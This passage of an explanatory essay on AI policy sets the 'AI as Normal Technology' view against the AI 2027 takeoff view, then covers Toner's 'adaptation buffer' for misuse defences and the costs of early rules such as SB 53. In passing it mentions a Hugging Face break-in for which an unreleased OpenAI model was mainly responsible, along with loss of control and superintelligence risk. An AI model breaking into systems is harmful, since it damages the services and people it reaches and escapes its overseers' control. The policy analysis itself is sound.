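Narayanan and Kapoor still ask a lot of governments. They call for incident reporting, whistleblower protection, transparency from developers of high-stakes systems, early warning systems, and more technical expertise in government. They describe these as "no regret" policies, meaning that they help however AI develops. They also favour competition and open models, but admit that these could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They say governments should pursue these two cautiously and be ready to change course.

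### The reply from people who expect a takeoff

The AI Futures Project replied that the most aggressive users of AI, not the most careful, determine how fast it spreads. It cited a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Individuals had often started using it without waiting for their institutions' approval. This shows that institutions can't fully control adoption, but a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan is still making the decision.

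The group is more persuasive about which users matter. A takeoff could happen even if hospitals and factories took decades to adopt AI, as long as AI companies, governments and armies adopted it quickly. AI companies face few restrictions on using their own models for research. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their essay, although armies may have the strongest reasons to rush. The Hugging Face break-in is also a problem for their view that risk comes mainly from deployment, because OpenAI had not released the model mainly responsible for it.

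The AI Futures Project also rejects the category of speculative risk. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast misalignment with nuclear war, which they consider uncertain in a more ordinary way. Yet two groups of skilled forecasters disagreed by a factor of ten about the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. Like Russell and Krueger, the project argues for starting early, even on a danger 50 or 100 years away. It points out that doctors' past overuse of antibiotics left patients today with infections that are hard to treat.

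In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, explained why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find. Two months later, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which they wrote for Asterisk with three *AI 2027* authors, listed many things the two sides agreed on. Both sides think that AI able to do virtually everything the best humans can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect it that soon, because they think such AI would have to learn from long experience in the real world.

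Both sides want independent auditors to test models during and after training. They support detailed safety reports and stronger whistleblower protection, and oppose letting today's AI control critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They also agree that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous and governments should watch for it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement would lead to superintelligence, but concede that if it happens, their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong. A rule requiring companies to disclose how much of their research AI does would therefore appeal to both sides, but a limit on such research would not.

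These are only a few writers, and they agreed on aims rather than the wording of a law. But they support most of the measures in the lower part of the table, even though they disagree about takeoff roughly as much as anyone does.

The debate moved to misuse in May 2026. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is normal. He accepted that its economic effects would be gradual, but thought the danger of cyber and biological attacks could justify "extraordinary" rules, such as stopping companies from selling products the government considers too dangerous.

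Kapoor and Narayanan answered in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also from the Knight First Amendment Institute, acknowledging that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their argument about jobs relies on slow adoption, but their argument about misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same tools. For years, free software has found security flaws on a scale no person could match, and it became a standard tool for defenders. They still expect the transition to AI to be rough, with hospitals, schools and power grids at real risk.

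This greatly limits what anyone can infer from slow adoption. Slow adoption may give people decades to adjust to AI at work, but it doesn't protect a hospital from a hacker who started using a new model this morning. Kapoor and Narayanan also admit that governments have done little to build resilience, partly because it requires legislation, funding and cooperation between many agencies. A government that cites their work to justify lighter rules but doesn't pay for the defences has adopted only half of their proposal.

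### How long defenders have

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, shares their preference for resilience but worries more about how little time there is to build it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, she explains that training the best model keeps getting more expensive, while matching any fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper. She imagines a world where a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Eventually, officials would have to monitor everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

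She calls the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. They can prepare power grid operators for new kinds of attack, screen orders for synthetic DNA, expand vaccine production and stockpile protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged governments to treat such preparation as a crucial complement to restrictions on what AI can do.

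The buffer is short. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Suppose a country needs 12 months (an invented figure) to secure the computers in all its hospitals, and starts on the day a closed model is first shown to be able to break into them. If the work goes at a steady pace, a third of the hospitals will be secure when an open model catches up, and the last ones will remain exposed for another eight months.

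Toner suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay the release of open models with the new capability, or researchers can forecast the capability before any model has it. Slow progress makes forecasting more useful. Suppose officials start work when models reach half the dangerous level of ability, and the lag of open models stays at four months:

| Time for ability to double | Total time before open models reach the dangerous level | Time exposed with a 12-month defence |
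| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 months | 12 months | None |
| 4 months | 8 months | 4 months |
| 2 months | 6 months | 6 months |

At the slowest rate in the table, the defence is ready just in time, but only if somebody is testing the models, notices when they are halfway there, and has the money to begin. A government that cancels the testing because progress is slow loses the advantage that slow progress gave it.

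Fast progress would also create several problems at once. If each defence takes a year, a country facing a new threat every 12 months needs one programme at a time, while a country facing one every two months needs six. Toner says she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new kinds of misuse, economic disruption and possible loss of control all arrive within a few years. She restricts her argument to misuse because humans have long experience of people misusing dangerous tools but none of machines more capable than themselves.

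### The costs of regulating too early

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that rules written too soon may do harm by locking in categories that don't fit the technology. A law that treats all AI in insurance as high-risk groups software that reads scanned forms with software that decides claims. If a law recognises only fully automated decisions and human ones, companies have little reason to develop better forms of oversight in between.

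SB 53 has a version of this problem because it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 4 × 10²⁶ calculations today, and better methods halve that number every year. After two years, a developer could produce the same ability without exceeding the threshold. The legislature foresaw this, noting that smaller companies' models might become dangerous and require further legislation.

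Early restrictions can also limit people's freedom for little benefit. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a US Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions on the internet. As Kapoor and Narayanan recount, the government also restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations removed most of these limits, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

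These examples count most against licences and bans. Reporting rules are much less burdensome, but they still impose some burden, and an analysis for the California State Assembly lists TechNet among the industry groups that opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it. The law puts its heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which can afford the paperwork.

The case for waiting is strongest if highly capable AI is decades away. A law passed in 2026 that specified how to test the AI of 2050 would probably be useless by then. But legislators will write better rules in the 2040s if they have 20 years of incident reports to learn from, which nobody can collect afterwards. *Radical Optionality* warns that uncertainty about AI tempts governments to delay, and that delay has its own risks. Acting too early is also easier to undo than waiting too long, because a government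 can repeal a reporting rule that turns out to be pointless but can't take back an open model that turns out to be dangerous.
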